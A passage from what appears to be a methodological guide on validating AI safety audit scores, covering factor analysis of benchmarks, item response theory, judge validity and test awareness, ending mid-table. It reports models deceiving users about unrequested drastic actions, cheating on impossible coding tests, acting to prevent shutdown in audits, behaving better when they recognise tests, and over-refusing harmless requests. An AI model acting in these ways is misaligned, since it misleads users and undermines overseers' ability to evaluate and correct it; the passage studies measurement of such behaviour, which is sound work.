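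The usual way to choose the number of factors starts from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one independent direction, and they sum to the number of dimensions. If five dimensions all correlate at 0.60, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.60 = 3.4, or 68% of the total. Parallel analysis keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from random data of the same size. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the same eigenvalues but summarizes all the variance, including noise, rather than only the variance the dimensions share.

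With few target models, every correlation in the matrix is uncertain. A correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.86 across ten unrelated models, and from 0.34 to 0.63 across 100.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which compares safety benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe records of agent behavior from unsafe ones, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Across the first seven models, recognizing safe records on R-Judge had a rank correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Parallel analysis of the 18 models' scores retained no factors.

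Models from the same developer make the problem worse, because they aren't independent. Removing one developer at a time changed the +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found five factors in how models from 17 developers described themselves. Most of the factors remained when any one developer was removed. But without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to its original version fell to 0.61, where 0.95 or more counts as equivalent. An evaluator should therefore repeat any factor analysis with each developer removed in turn.

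### Factors in safety benchmarks

The largest analysis of this kind covers whole benchmarks instead of the dimensions of one rubric. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated 134 models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks and factor-analyzed the estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three factors, though one form of parallel analysis supported only two, and they acknowledge that their data can't settle which number is right.

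| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, reversed, OR-Bench-Hard | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model does well by answering them. Scores on it correlated at about −0.7 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A model can therefore raise its average over a set of refusal benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind.

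Similar scoring methods could also explain the factors, because the benchmarks within each factor are scored in similar ways (see the last column of the table). Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither falls under refusal strictness. If a scoring method favors certain models' ways of answering, the benchmarks that use it will correlate for that reason alone. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same set of judges would show how much of the three-factor structure remains. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings and not necessarily validated constructs.

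Other tests have produced a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, was close to one-dimensional, with an eigenvalue dominance ratio of 7.37. The number of dimensions in "safety" therefore depends on what a test covers. One may be enough for a set of similar requests, but a set that also includes truthfulness and over-refusal needs more.

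### Item response theory with several dimensions

Ordinary factor analysis works badly on pass/fail data because a difference in difficulty limits how strongly two items can correlate. If half the models pass one item and 95% pass another, the correlation between the items can't exceed 0.23, even if both measure the same tendency. Factor analysis may then put easy and hard items on separate factors, which could be mistaken for two constructs.

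Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) estimates difficulty separately. It gives the probability that model *i* passes item *j* as

P(Y<sub>ij</sub> = 1) = σ( Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>jk</sub>(θ<sub>ik</sub> − b<sub>jk</sub>) ),

where

- θ<sub>ik</sub> is the model's ability on dimension *k*
- a<sub>jk</sub> is the item's discrimination, or how strongly it depends on that dimension
- b<sub>jk</sub> is the item's difficulty on that dimension
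- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose one item depends only on the first dimension and another only on the second, both with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0. A model with abilities of 1 and −1 has an 82% chance of passing the first and an 18% chance of passing the second. A model with abilities of 0 and 0 has a 50% chance on each. Both models have an expected average of 50%, although the first model is much weaker on one kind of item.

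### HarmBench

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used MIRT in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* to test whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains models' results in HELM Safety, a public suite of safety benchmarks. Of the four data sets that might measure this tendency, three had average pass rates of 92% to 94% and hardly separated the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Its 398 usable items are 199 direct requests ("standard"), 99 requests set in a longer context ("contextual") and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

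Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses from 81 models, fitted each statistical model to the rest and predicted the hidden responses. They repeated this with five different splits. Log-loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the statistical model gave to what happened, so lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every item would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

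| Statistical model | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten dimensions, found without item labels | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-dimensional model beat the best one-dimensional model in all five splits. The seven-dimensional model predicted slightly better than the three-dimensional one, but not by enough to justify its extra parameters. This is good evidence that one dimension is too few, though it doesn't establish that three is the right number.

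Abilities on standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.785. Ability on copyright requests correlated at only 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright items depend mostly on memorization, because a model that never memorized a song can't reproduce it even if it wouldn't refuse.

Without the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome by about one percentage point. The one-dimensional model used here was also of a type that had done poorly on the full data (log-loss 0.470), so a better one might narrow the gap. Most of the case against a single HarmBench score therefore comes from the copyright items. The evidence that standard and contextual requests measure different constructs is much weaker,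 and the paper doesn't claim to have shown that they do.

### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning if two groups of models with the same overall ability pass it at different rates. Suppose that, among models with moderate refusal ability, six of eight models from one developer pass an item and two of four from another do. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 1 in the second, for an odds ratio of 3. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines such comparisons across bands of ability. A persistent difference suggests that the item measures something besides that ability.

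Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands. They set the threshold for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 data sets in which the developer made no difference. The method flagged 13 items when they matched models on a single HarmBench score, but one when they matched them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability.

A single score can create such flags by itself. If one developer's models do relatively well on copyright and the other's on direct requests, models with the same total will differ on both kinds of item. Separate scores remove that cause, but they may hide real differences between developers, because each ability estimate comes from the same items that the method is testing.

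The drop from 13 flagged items to 1 also depends on a strict threshold that allows for the number of items tested. With a looser threshold for each item, the number of flags fell from 94 to 50, which is still more than the 20 or so expected by chance among 398 items. Some developer differences therefore probably remain within the three types of request.

Differential item functioning is separate from a difference in average safety. Models available only through their developers passed 77.6% of the items and openly downloadable models passed 50.7%, but the researchers flagged no items for it at the strict threshold when they compared the two groups.

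The paper lists further limits. The 81 models are a convenience sample clustered by developer. Two language-model judges scored the responses on a five-point scale, and the analysis counted a response as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score. The results cover one release of HELM Safety, and scoring HarmBench with its original method might give a different structure.

A safety team could treat each scenario as an item and check whether some scenarios are unusually hard for one developer's models, given their overall deception scores. However, even 11 models in a group is a small sample for this method, and most audits have fewer.

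### Petri's active dimensions

Gautam and colleagues checked how many of Petri's 38 default dimensions carried information in their Norwegian audits. They compared normal target models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and small models with larger ones.

| Result | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Never scored above the minimum | 13 |
| Did so in fewer than 5% of transcripts | 8 |
| Did so more often, but hardly differed in either comparison | 3 |
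| Active, meaning they differed clearly in at least one comparison | 14 |

In a PCA of the 14 active dimensions, the first component explained 52.7% of the variance. It took four components to explain 80% and six to explain 90%. At first glance, the 38-dimension rubric measured about four to six distinct things.

That first component may be larger than it would be in an ordinary comparison of models. The paper doesn't specify which target models went into the PCA, but its protocol included both the normal and the altered versions. Pooling such different groups creates correlations. Suppose two dimensions are uncorrelated among normal models and also among altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 point in each group. If the altered models score 3.5 points higher on both dimensions, pooling equal numbers from each group produces a correlation of

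(3.5/2)² / (1 + (3.5/2)²) = 0.75.

A gap of 3.5 points is realistic, because "concerning", "disappointing" and "needs attention" all differed by more than that between the 9-billion-parameter model and its altered version. Choosing the 14 dimensions partly because they responded to this contrast strengthens the effect. The pooled result still shows that many scores change together when someone removes a model's refusals. To learn whether the dimensions are distinct among models that a developer might release, the evaluator should leave out the altered models, or at least subtract each group's average first.

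Some of the overlap comes from the rubric. The 14 active dimensions include "concerning", "concerning with no mitigating factors", "disappointing", "needs attention" and "admirable". All five are overall impressions of the same transcript. "Scenario realism", one of the dimensions that describe the audit, is also active.

The 13 dimensions that never rose above the minimum score aren't necessarily redundant, because the audits used only eight scenarios and one family of target models. A sabotage dimension, for example, can hardly score above the minimum in a scenario that offers nothing to sabotage. Before drawing any conclusion about a dimension that stayed at the minimum, an evaluator should count the scenarios that gave the target model a real opportunity for the conduct it measures.

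### Near-identical rankings on every criterion

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found much stronger overlap on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. The paper calls this "factor collapse" and attributes it to the judges' inability to tell the criteria apart.

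That explanation is plausible, particularly for safety, because few ordinary user questions raise a safety issue and a judge may score safety from its general impression of the answer. But better models also tend to write answers that are more correct, more complete and better presented, so high correlations would appear even with perfect judges. Scoring correctness, conciseness and style separately changed the scores considerably but largely preserved the ranking of models, so asking for all the criteria at once is not the main cause of the high correlations.

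Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five criterion scores predicted each judge's overall verdict. The scores explained 74% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, whose verdicts evidently depended on something other than its criterion scores. An evaluator who wants a total score is safer calculating it from the dimension scores with a published formula than asking the judge for one.

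### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

High correlations between dimensions could come from the models or from the judges. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to separate these explanations. The evaluator measures several attributes (traits) by several methods and compares all the correlations. In the invented matrix below, the traits are three dimensions, the methods are two judges, and the correlations are across transcripts. Figures in parentheses are correlations between a judge's scores and its own scores from a second call.

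| | Deception, judge 1 | Sycophancy, judge 1 | Misuse, judge 1 | Deception, judge 2 | Sycophancy, judge 2 | Misuse, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, judge 1 | (0.92) | | | | | |
| Sycophancy, judge 1 | 0.62 | (0.89) | | | | |
| Misuse, judge 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | (0.94) | | | |
| Deception, judge 2 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | (0.90) | | |
| Sycophancy, judge 2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | (0.87) | |
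| Misuse, judge 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.33 | (0.93) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomic assessments, restates Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a matrix. The main ones amount to three checks:

1. Two judges' scores for the same dimension should correlate well. Here the correlations are 0.70 for deception, 0.48 for sycophancy and 0.78 for misuse.
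2. Each of these should be higher than the correlations between different dimensions scored by different judges. Misuse passes easily, but sycophancy only just does, at 0.48 against 0.45 and 0.46.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different dimensions scored by the same judge. Sycophancy fails, because each judge's sycophancy scores correlate more strongly with its own deception scores (0.62 and 0.58) than with the other judge's sycophancy scores.

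Misuse is clearly a distinct dimension in this example, but each judge's sycophancy scores reflect that judge's view of deception at least as much as any sycophancy that both judges recognize.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which Feuer and colleagues include in their validity index, summarizes the comparison for a pair of dimensions. With judges as methods, the evaluator divides the average correlation between the two dimensions across judges by the geometric mean of the two same-dimension correlations. For deception and sycophancy this is

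0.455 / √(0.70 × 0.48) = 0.78,

compared with 0.31 for deception and misuse. Researchers often treat values above 0.85 or 0.90 as a sign that two measures aren't distinct. The ratio corrects for disagreement between judges, but illusory halo that both judges share makes it too high.

The methods should therefore differ as much as possible. Contreras compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behavior by people and by language-model judges. For responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them), the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the language-model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. With 25 models, this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to include human scores as one of the methods.

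Things other than judges can also serve as methods. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix whose methods are ways of presenting a question, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a persona. For an audit, the most useful alternative to judges is kinds of scenario.

### Scenarios as methods

Employers encountered the scenario problem in assessment centres, which they use to select managers. Candidates complete several exercises, such as a group discussion, a role-play and paperwork, and assessors rate them after each one on dimensions such as leadership and planning. In 1982, Paul Sackett and George Dreher examined ratings from three organizations, treating the exercises as methods. Ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise tended to correlate more strongly than ratings of the same dimension in different exercises. Their factor analyses produced factors that matched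 the exercises rather than the dimensions.

Many researchers first took this as evidence that the ratings were invalid, but candidates might really behave differently in different situations. Someone who leads well in a group may do badly at everything in a role-play. Correlations can't separate such differences from assessor bias when only one assessor rates each exercise, so later researchers returned to variance components.

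Dan Putka and Brian Hoffman (2013) analyzed three large sets of ratings from one assessment program and concluded that most forms of assessor bias were trivial. They also found that the share of variance that was reliable depended heavily on how far the ratings had been averaged. Duncan Jackson and colleagues (2016) attributed at most 1.11% of the variance in ratings of 698 candidates directly to the dimensions. Even after the ratings were averaged, general performance and exercises accounted for nearly all the reliable variance.

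A safety evaluator can do the same analysis by adding dimension to the equation for variance components. The target model × dimension component then measures lasting differences between models' profiles, and the target model × dimension × scenario component measures how much those profiles change between scenarios. If, to use invented values, the first is 0.10 and the second, including leftover noise, is 0.60, the reliability of profile differences is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60), or 0.14, in a single scenario and 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60 / 20), or 0.77, when averaged over 20 scenarios. Dimensions that look meaningless in single transcripts can therefore still be useful in averages, unless the first component is close to zero, as it apparently was in Jackson and colleagues' data.

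Some audit scenarios give the target model no opportunity to show one of the dimensions, a problem that assessment centres try to avoid. A scenario about leaking documents, for example, may give the model no opportunity to flatter anyone, so its sycophancy score will be 1 whatever the model is like. If each dimension can appear only in its own scenarios, nobody can tell whether a high score reflects the dimension or the scenario. The analysis needs several kinds of scenario that each allow at least two of the dimensions to appear, such as a coding task in which the target model could hide a failed test or praise a bad design.

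### Merging, rewriting, dropping or keeping a dimension

Two dimensions are good candidates for merging if they remain almost perfectly correlated across models and across transcripts, even with different judges, and no decision would depend on the difference between them. Petri's "concerning" and "concerning with no mitigating factors" may be such a pair for a team that only wants to rank models. Loading on the same factor isn't enough to justify merging. For example, HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard load on the same factor with opposite signs, and merging them would hide the difference between a model that refuses dangerous requests and one that refuses everything.

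If judges agree poorly on a dimension, or each judge's scores on it mostly follow its scores on another dimension, the definition needs rewriting to specify what conduct counts and what belongs under other dimensions. The evaluator should then test the new definition on fresh transcripts, because a definition adjusted to fit one set will look better on that set than on others. If the rewritten dimension still fails and no decision depends on it, dropping it is reasonable and leaves judges fewer criteria to confuse.

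A strong correlation alone is a poor reason to drop a dimension, because it describes typical transcripts, while safety decisions often depend on unusual ones. If two dimensions correlate at 0.90 and both follow a bell curve, more than a third of the transcripts in the worst 5% on one are outside the worst 5% on the other.

Expert human ratings show the same thing. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former consultants score 210 AI-written reports on five criteria. The criteria correlated at 0.45 to 0.74, and the first component of the published correlation matrix explains about 68% of its variance. The paper estimates that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities. It still keeps all five criteria, partly because some reports fell short of the acceptance standard only on accurate data, only on correct execution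 or only on usable format.

Factor analysis can't assign a dimension to a factor if nearly all its scores are 1, because the scores hardly vary. If the dimension measures severe conduct, the evaluator should check the judge on anchor transcripts that contain that conduct. If the judge identifies the conduct and doesn't confuse it with other dimensions, the dimension should stay in the rubric as a separate count.

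## Checking that scores mean what the rubric says

A judge that counts honest mistakes as deception could pass all the tests described so far, because its deception scores could be reliable and distinct from its scores on every other dimension. To find out what a score means, an evaluator needs a theory of what should raise it and experiments that could prove the theory wrong.

### Three accounts of validity

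Psychologists disagree about what makes a score valid. Older textbooks listed separate kinds of validity, such as whether a test covers its subject and whether it predicts some outcome. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick combined them into one judgment of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores and the actions based on it. On this view, validity is a property of the interpretation, so a deception score could be valid for comparing coding assistants but not therapy chatbots.

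Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. For example, the scenarios might all give the target model a reason to lie about finished work but no chance to mislead by omission. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores, as when factual ignorance raises a deception score. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as evidence about validity. If developers train models to get low deception scores, the models may learn to deceive in ways the judge misses.

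In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that this mixes two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. A deception score could accurately measure deception and still be a poor basis for a release decision, perhaps because it ignores how much harm each lie does.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, started from a practical complaint. The literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing which kinds a specific case needs. Kane's answer was to spell out the interpretation and let its details determine the evidence. In its later form, the argument runs from score to decision in four steps:

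- Scoring: a 7 reflects the deception in that transcript.
- Generalization: the average would be similar with other scenarios, runs and judges.
- Extrapolation: the target model behaves similarly in real use.
- Decision: acting on the score, for instance by blocking a release, is justified.

Generalizability theory covers only the generalization step.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They recommended that researchers study how the attribute affects the scores instead of how it correlates with other attributes. For a deception dimension to be valid in this sense, target models would have to differ in a real tendency to mislead, and those differences would have to cause the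 differences in their scores.

Such a tendency may not exist. When Stewart and colleagues tested HarmBench against this requirement, they considered refusal a strong candidate because an identifiable training process produces it. Developers don't normally train models to deceive, though, so lies about failed work, lies told to stay in an assigned role and insincere praise could have separate causes and correlate only weakly.

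In that case Borsboom and colleagues would deny that the average measures a single attribute, although each part might still be measurable. An evaluator following Kane could defend a modest claim, for example that the average summarizes how seriously a model deceived users in these scenarios. Stewart and colleagues similarly accept that a mixed score can rank models on overall safety, but not that it shows one model is safer on a particular attribute.

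Kane's steps are the most useful for organizing the work because they show which part of a claim lacks support. The causal requirement is more useful for choosing experiments. If deception causes the score, changing the amount of deception should change the score, and changing other things should not. Messick also thought that group differences and experimental manipulations probably reveal more about a score's meaning than correlations do.

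### Whether the rubric covers the construct

An evaluator can look for Messick's two threats before running any audit, by asking experts what the rubric omits and what it includes needlessly. A standard index for one criterion is the content validity ratio,

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2),

where *n* of *N* experts call the criterion essential. If four of five do, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. It is 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does.

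Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, automated this and other checks for 60 rubrics that experts had written for general AI agent tasks. A panel of five expert personas, played by GPT-5.5, judged how essential each criterion was. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria with more weight tended to be the ones the panel judged less essential. This shows that the human experts and the language model disagreed, and either could be wrong.

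Aich and colleagues also damaged good rubrics in known ways, for example by deleting criteria or making them easy to game. A simple classifier identified which of eight faults they had introduced 75.0% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when asked directly. The comparison favors the classifier because it used the change from each original rubric, while Opus saw only one version. Opus recognized just 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a safety team that asks a language model to criticize its rubric should expect false alarms and have people check each complaint.

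### Known groups

A known-groups test compares target models that should differ on the construct for a reason established independently of the scores. Gautam and colleagues did this with their ordinary and refusal-removed Qwen3.5 models. They measured separation by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run of the refusal-removed model scores worse than a randomly chosen run of the ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Ten runs in each group make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.99 can mean that a single pair was in the wrong order.

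| Target model size (parameters) | "Concerning" | "Unprompted bizarre behavior" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.83 (0.65 to 0.97) |
| 9 billion | 1.00 | 0.39 (0.18 to 0.64) |
| 35 billion | 1.00 | 0.54 (0.35 to 0.73) |

The figures for "concerning" cover four combinations of judge and auditor, and those for bizarre behavior cover one. Scores for bizarre behavior had depended heavily on the target model in the variance analysis, but they were related more to the model's size than to its safety, and the smallest model scored higher than the largest.

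Scores on "concerning" also changed with model size, so their near-perfect separation doesn't rule out some influence from capability. The contrast more clearly supports three narrower dimensions: cooperation with misuse, obeying the user over the system message, and counterfactual bad behavior. Gautam and colleagues found that scores on these changed clearly when refusals were removed but differed by less than half a point between the smallest and largest models.

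A lower AUROC doesn't always mean a worse instrument. In SimpleAudit, switching to a stronger auditor lowered the AUROC for the smallest target model from 0.97 to 0.89 with one judge. The stronger auditor pushed the ordinary model's scores down toward those of the altered version, which were already near the bottom of the scale.

The contrast leaves three important questions open:

- It tests whether scores respond to refusal training. A model without refusals will help with more crimes, but there is no particular reason for it to lie more to its user. Even a large change in its deception score would be weak evidence that the score measures deception.
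- The groups are extremely different. A rubric can separate a model from its altered twin perfectly and still fail to separate two models that a developer might release.
- Removing refusals may change other things. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) found that an original Gemma model less often produced the concrete evidence that a defensive security task required, even when it did not refuse. The study calls its modified models "empirical probes, not clean causal counterfactuals".

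A better test for deception would compare models that differ in how deceptive they are. An evaluator could train two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, one with honest reports of failed tests and the other with reports that hide them. The dishonest copy should score higher on deception but about the same on misuse. Researchers already build related models; *AuditBench* (2026), for example, evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviors.

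### Controlled edits

Comparing known groups tests the whole chain from target model to score, while editing a transcript tests only the judge but with much better control. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* requires a judge's verdict to stay the same after an edit that preserves the construct and to change after an edit that alters it. Most earlier research on judges tested only the first requirement, which a judge could meet by giving everything the same score.

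The construct in the study was scientific overclaiming, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example by extending it to a larger population. Others made the claim more forceful, for example by deleting "may". A third group changed only the formatting, tone or word order. One family of language models wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited then judged whether the edited version claimed more.

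This human check removed many faulty items. People confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim but only 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it. The researchers dropped all the edits meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its meaning, because people couldn't agree whether the meaning had changed.

Seven judges from developers not involved in writing or checking the edits then graded the sentences. The researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a cutoff that left each judge's verdict unchanged on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

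| Judge | Verdict unchanged after a harmless edit | Verdict changed after a meaningful edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| Average of all seven | 94.5% | 31.9% |

Llama 4 Scout was the least sensitive judge but among the most stable, so an evaluator who chose a judge for stability could have picked the worst one. All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater force (38.3% versus 26.2% on average), although the gap was negligible for one judge. They detected only 21.0% of deleted hedges.

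These results don't give an error rate for safety judges. Several of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, the edits were often only a word or two, and a judge could detect a change without moving its grade past the cutoff. A lie about test results is usually much more obvious than a missing "may". Still, overstating one's own results is a common form of deception in coding agents, and changing "the tests should pass" to "the tests pass" is about as small an edit as the ones these judges were given.

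For a deception dimension, the most informative edit changes what the target model knew and leaves its words alone. Suppose the model tells its user that all the tests passed, and the log of its tools confirms this. An evaluator could make these versions:

| Edit | Deception score |
|---|---|
| The log shows two failures before the model's message | Should rise |
| The log wrongly shows that every test passed, and the failures come to light only later | Should stay low |
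| The log shows two failures, and the model mentions only the tests that passed | Should rise |
| The honest report is longer, blunter or in a different format | Should stay low |

A judge that treats every falsehood as deception will fail on the honest mistake in the second row. But the expected scores depend on the rubric. Under Fogliato and colleagues' definition, which ignores intent, the honest mistake should score high. The evaluator has to choose a definition of deception before making the edits.

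### Evidence from outside the audit

Good results on edited transcripts show that the judge scores deception correctly, but not that target models behave the same way outside the audit. Expert review, reported incidents and samples of real use can provide evidence from outside the audit.

Expert review is the easiest to arrange. When Anthropic noticed that Grok 4 had high scores for deceiving users in *Petri 2.0*, staff read the transcripts. They found that the model repeatedly took drastic action nobody had requested and then misrepresented it when questioned. This supports the label, because the high scores came from real misrepresentation. But reading only high-scoring transcripts can't reveal missed deception, and staff who know the scores may see what they expect. Reviewers should also read a random sample of low-scoring transcripts, without knowing any of the scores.

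Incident reports come from real use, but raw counts depend on how many people use a model and how closely anyone monitors it. If one model has 40 reported incidents in 10 million conversations and another has 10 in 1 million, the second has 2.5 times the incident rate. Even the rates aren't comparable if one developer looks harder for problems.

Scoring a random sample of real conversations from each model by the same rules avoids the problem of uneven reporting. People or different judges should do this scoring, since the audit's own judge would carry its biases into both sets of scores. The audit should predict which models deceive more, but not how often, because its scenarios deliberately provoke bad behavior. With only six models, even a correlation of 0.80 between audit scores and deception in real use would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.98.

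The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Petri audit scores for four behaviors linked to loss of control, tested in 16 scenarios. The report is unusually clear that a high score doesn't establish that the model would do the same in deployment. The model would also need the ability to get past real controls, a real opportunity to do so, and a tendency that persists outside scenarios it may recognize as artificial. Beam's developer therefore interprets the scores together with evidence from live deployment.

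The product built around a model can also change its behavior. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models in four scaffolds, with 180 transcripts in total. A scaffold meant to help users verify answers raised one model's score for verification support to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. The test was small and didn't measure deception, but it is a good reason to audit the finished product as well as the bare model.

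Some developers will have no usable deployment data, especially before a first release. Messick accepted that evaluators sometimes have to do without such evidence, provided that other evidence convincingly supports the interpretation. For an unreleased model, evaluators have to rely more on known groups and edited transcripts, and they should make a weaker claim about real use.

### Capability and response length

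Capability can affect a deception score in both directions. A weak model makes more mistakes that look like lies, while a strong one may deceive so skillfully that the judge doesn't notice. It can also create a misleading match with outside evidence. Suppose that audit scores and deception in real use correlate at 0.60 across models, and that each correlates at −0.70 with general capability. The correlation that remains after allowing for capability is

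(0.60 − 0.70²) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.22,

so most of the apparent agreement could arise because weaker models do worse on both measures.

The 0.22 isn't necessarily the better figure. If capable models deceive less because they can finish the task honestly, subtracting capability removes a real cause of honesty. Messick warned that researchers often dispute what counts as irrelevant, and gave the example of a mathematics test that also requires clear writing. Reporting the correlation both ways shows readers how much it depends on this choice.

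One reason response length matters is that it can bias the judge or the human labels used to check it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that a program reading only surface features, such as length and punctuation, picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time in four public data sets that researchers use to validate judges. In one of them, RewardBench, an attempt to remove the usual advantage of longer answers left the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs. An evaluator should test whether length alone predicts the human scores in an anchor set. If it does, a judge could agree with those scores without detecting any deception.

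The other reason is that longer transcripts give the model more opportunities to lie. If each factual claim has a 1% chance of being a lie, a transcript with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a transcript with 40 claims has a 33% chance. A verbose model then gets a worse score than a terse one that is equally honest per claim. That is fair if the dimension measures how often users encounter a lie, but not if it measures how readily the model lies.

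### Awareness of being tested

Messick described a kind of irrelevant variance in which clues in a task let some people do well without the ability the test measures. An unrealistic audit gives target models such clues, and models that behave better when tested get scores that are too good.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily a language model can spot a Petri audit. They showed a judge model an audit transcript and a real coding session and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as the real one, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. The audits tested for reward hacking, or cheating on a task, by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a bug to fix and a test that was impossible to pass, with instructions not to modify the tests.

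The win rate was 4.6% with Petri's ordinary auditor and 32.8% when the auditor could use real system messages, tool definitions and codebases. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly. *Petri 2.0* had similarly found that most target models misbehaved at broadly similar rates after Anthropic changed Petri to make audits more realistic.

Test awareness may still matter. With only 50 audits per condition, the comparison would reliably detect only a change of at least about 28 percentage points if about half the audits contained cheating, or about 17 points if a tenth did. The judge still identified the audit in two-thirds of the pairs, so a target model might have done so too. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the difference was very uncertain. Kissane and colleagues describe their result as preliminary.

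Some scenarios look artificial however realistic the setting is. In one audit, the target model learned that it would be shut down and that it could prevent the shutdown. Real resources alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real resources to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations if they involved harmful requests. A model may therefore behave as well in some real emergencies as it does in audits because it mistakes them for tests, in which case the audit score would be accurate for those emergencies.

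To check a deception dimension, an evaluator can write a more and a less realistic version of each scenario and compare the scores. The opportunity to deceive has to be equally easy to notice in both versions. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether the scores differ because the model recognized a test or because it noticed the opportunity in only one version.

### A worked validity argument

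Suppose a developer compares two coding assistants, Model A and Model B, on deception toward the user. Each model runs 60 scenarios twice, and a fixed panel of three judges scores each model's 120 transcripts. Model A averages 1.8 and Model B averages 2.6. The developer claims that Model B is more inclined than Model A to deceive its users in coding work. The results below are invented.

| Assumption | Evidence | Gap |
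|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the main ways a coding assistant could deceive | At least four of five programmers called each kind of deception in the rubric essential | They named an omission, false claims about where code came from |
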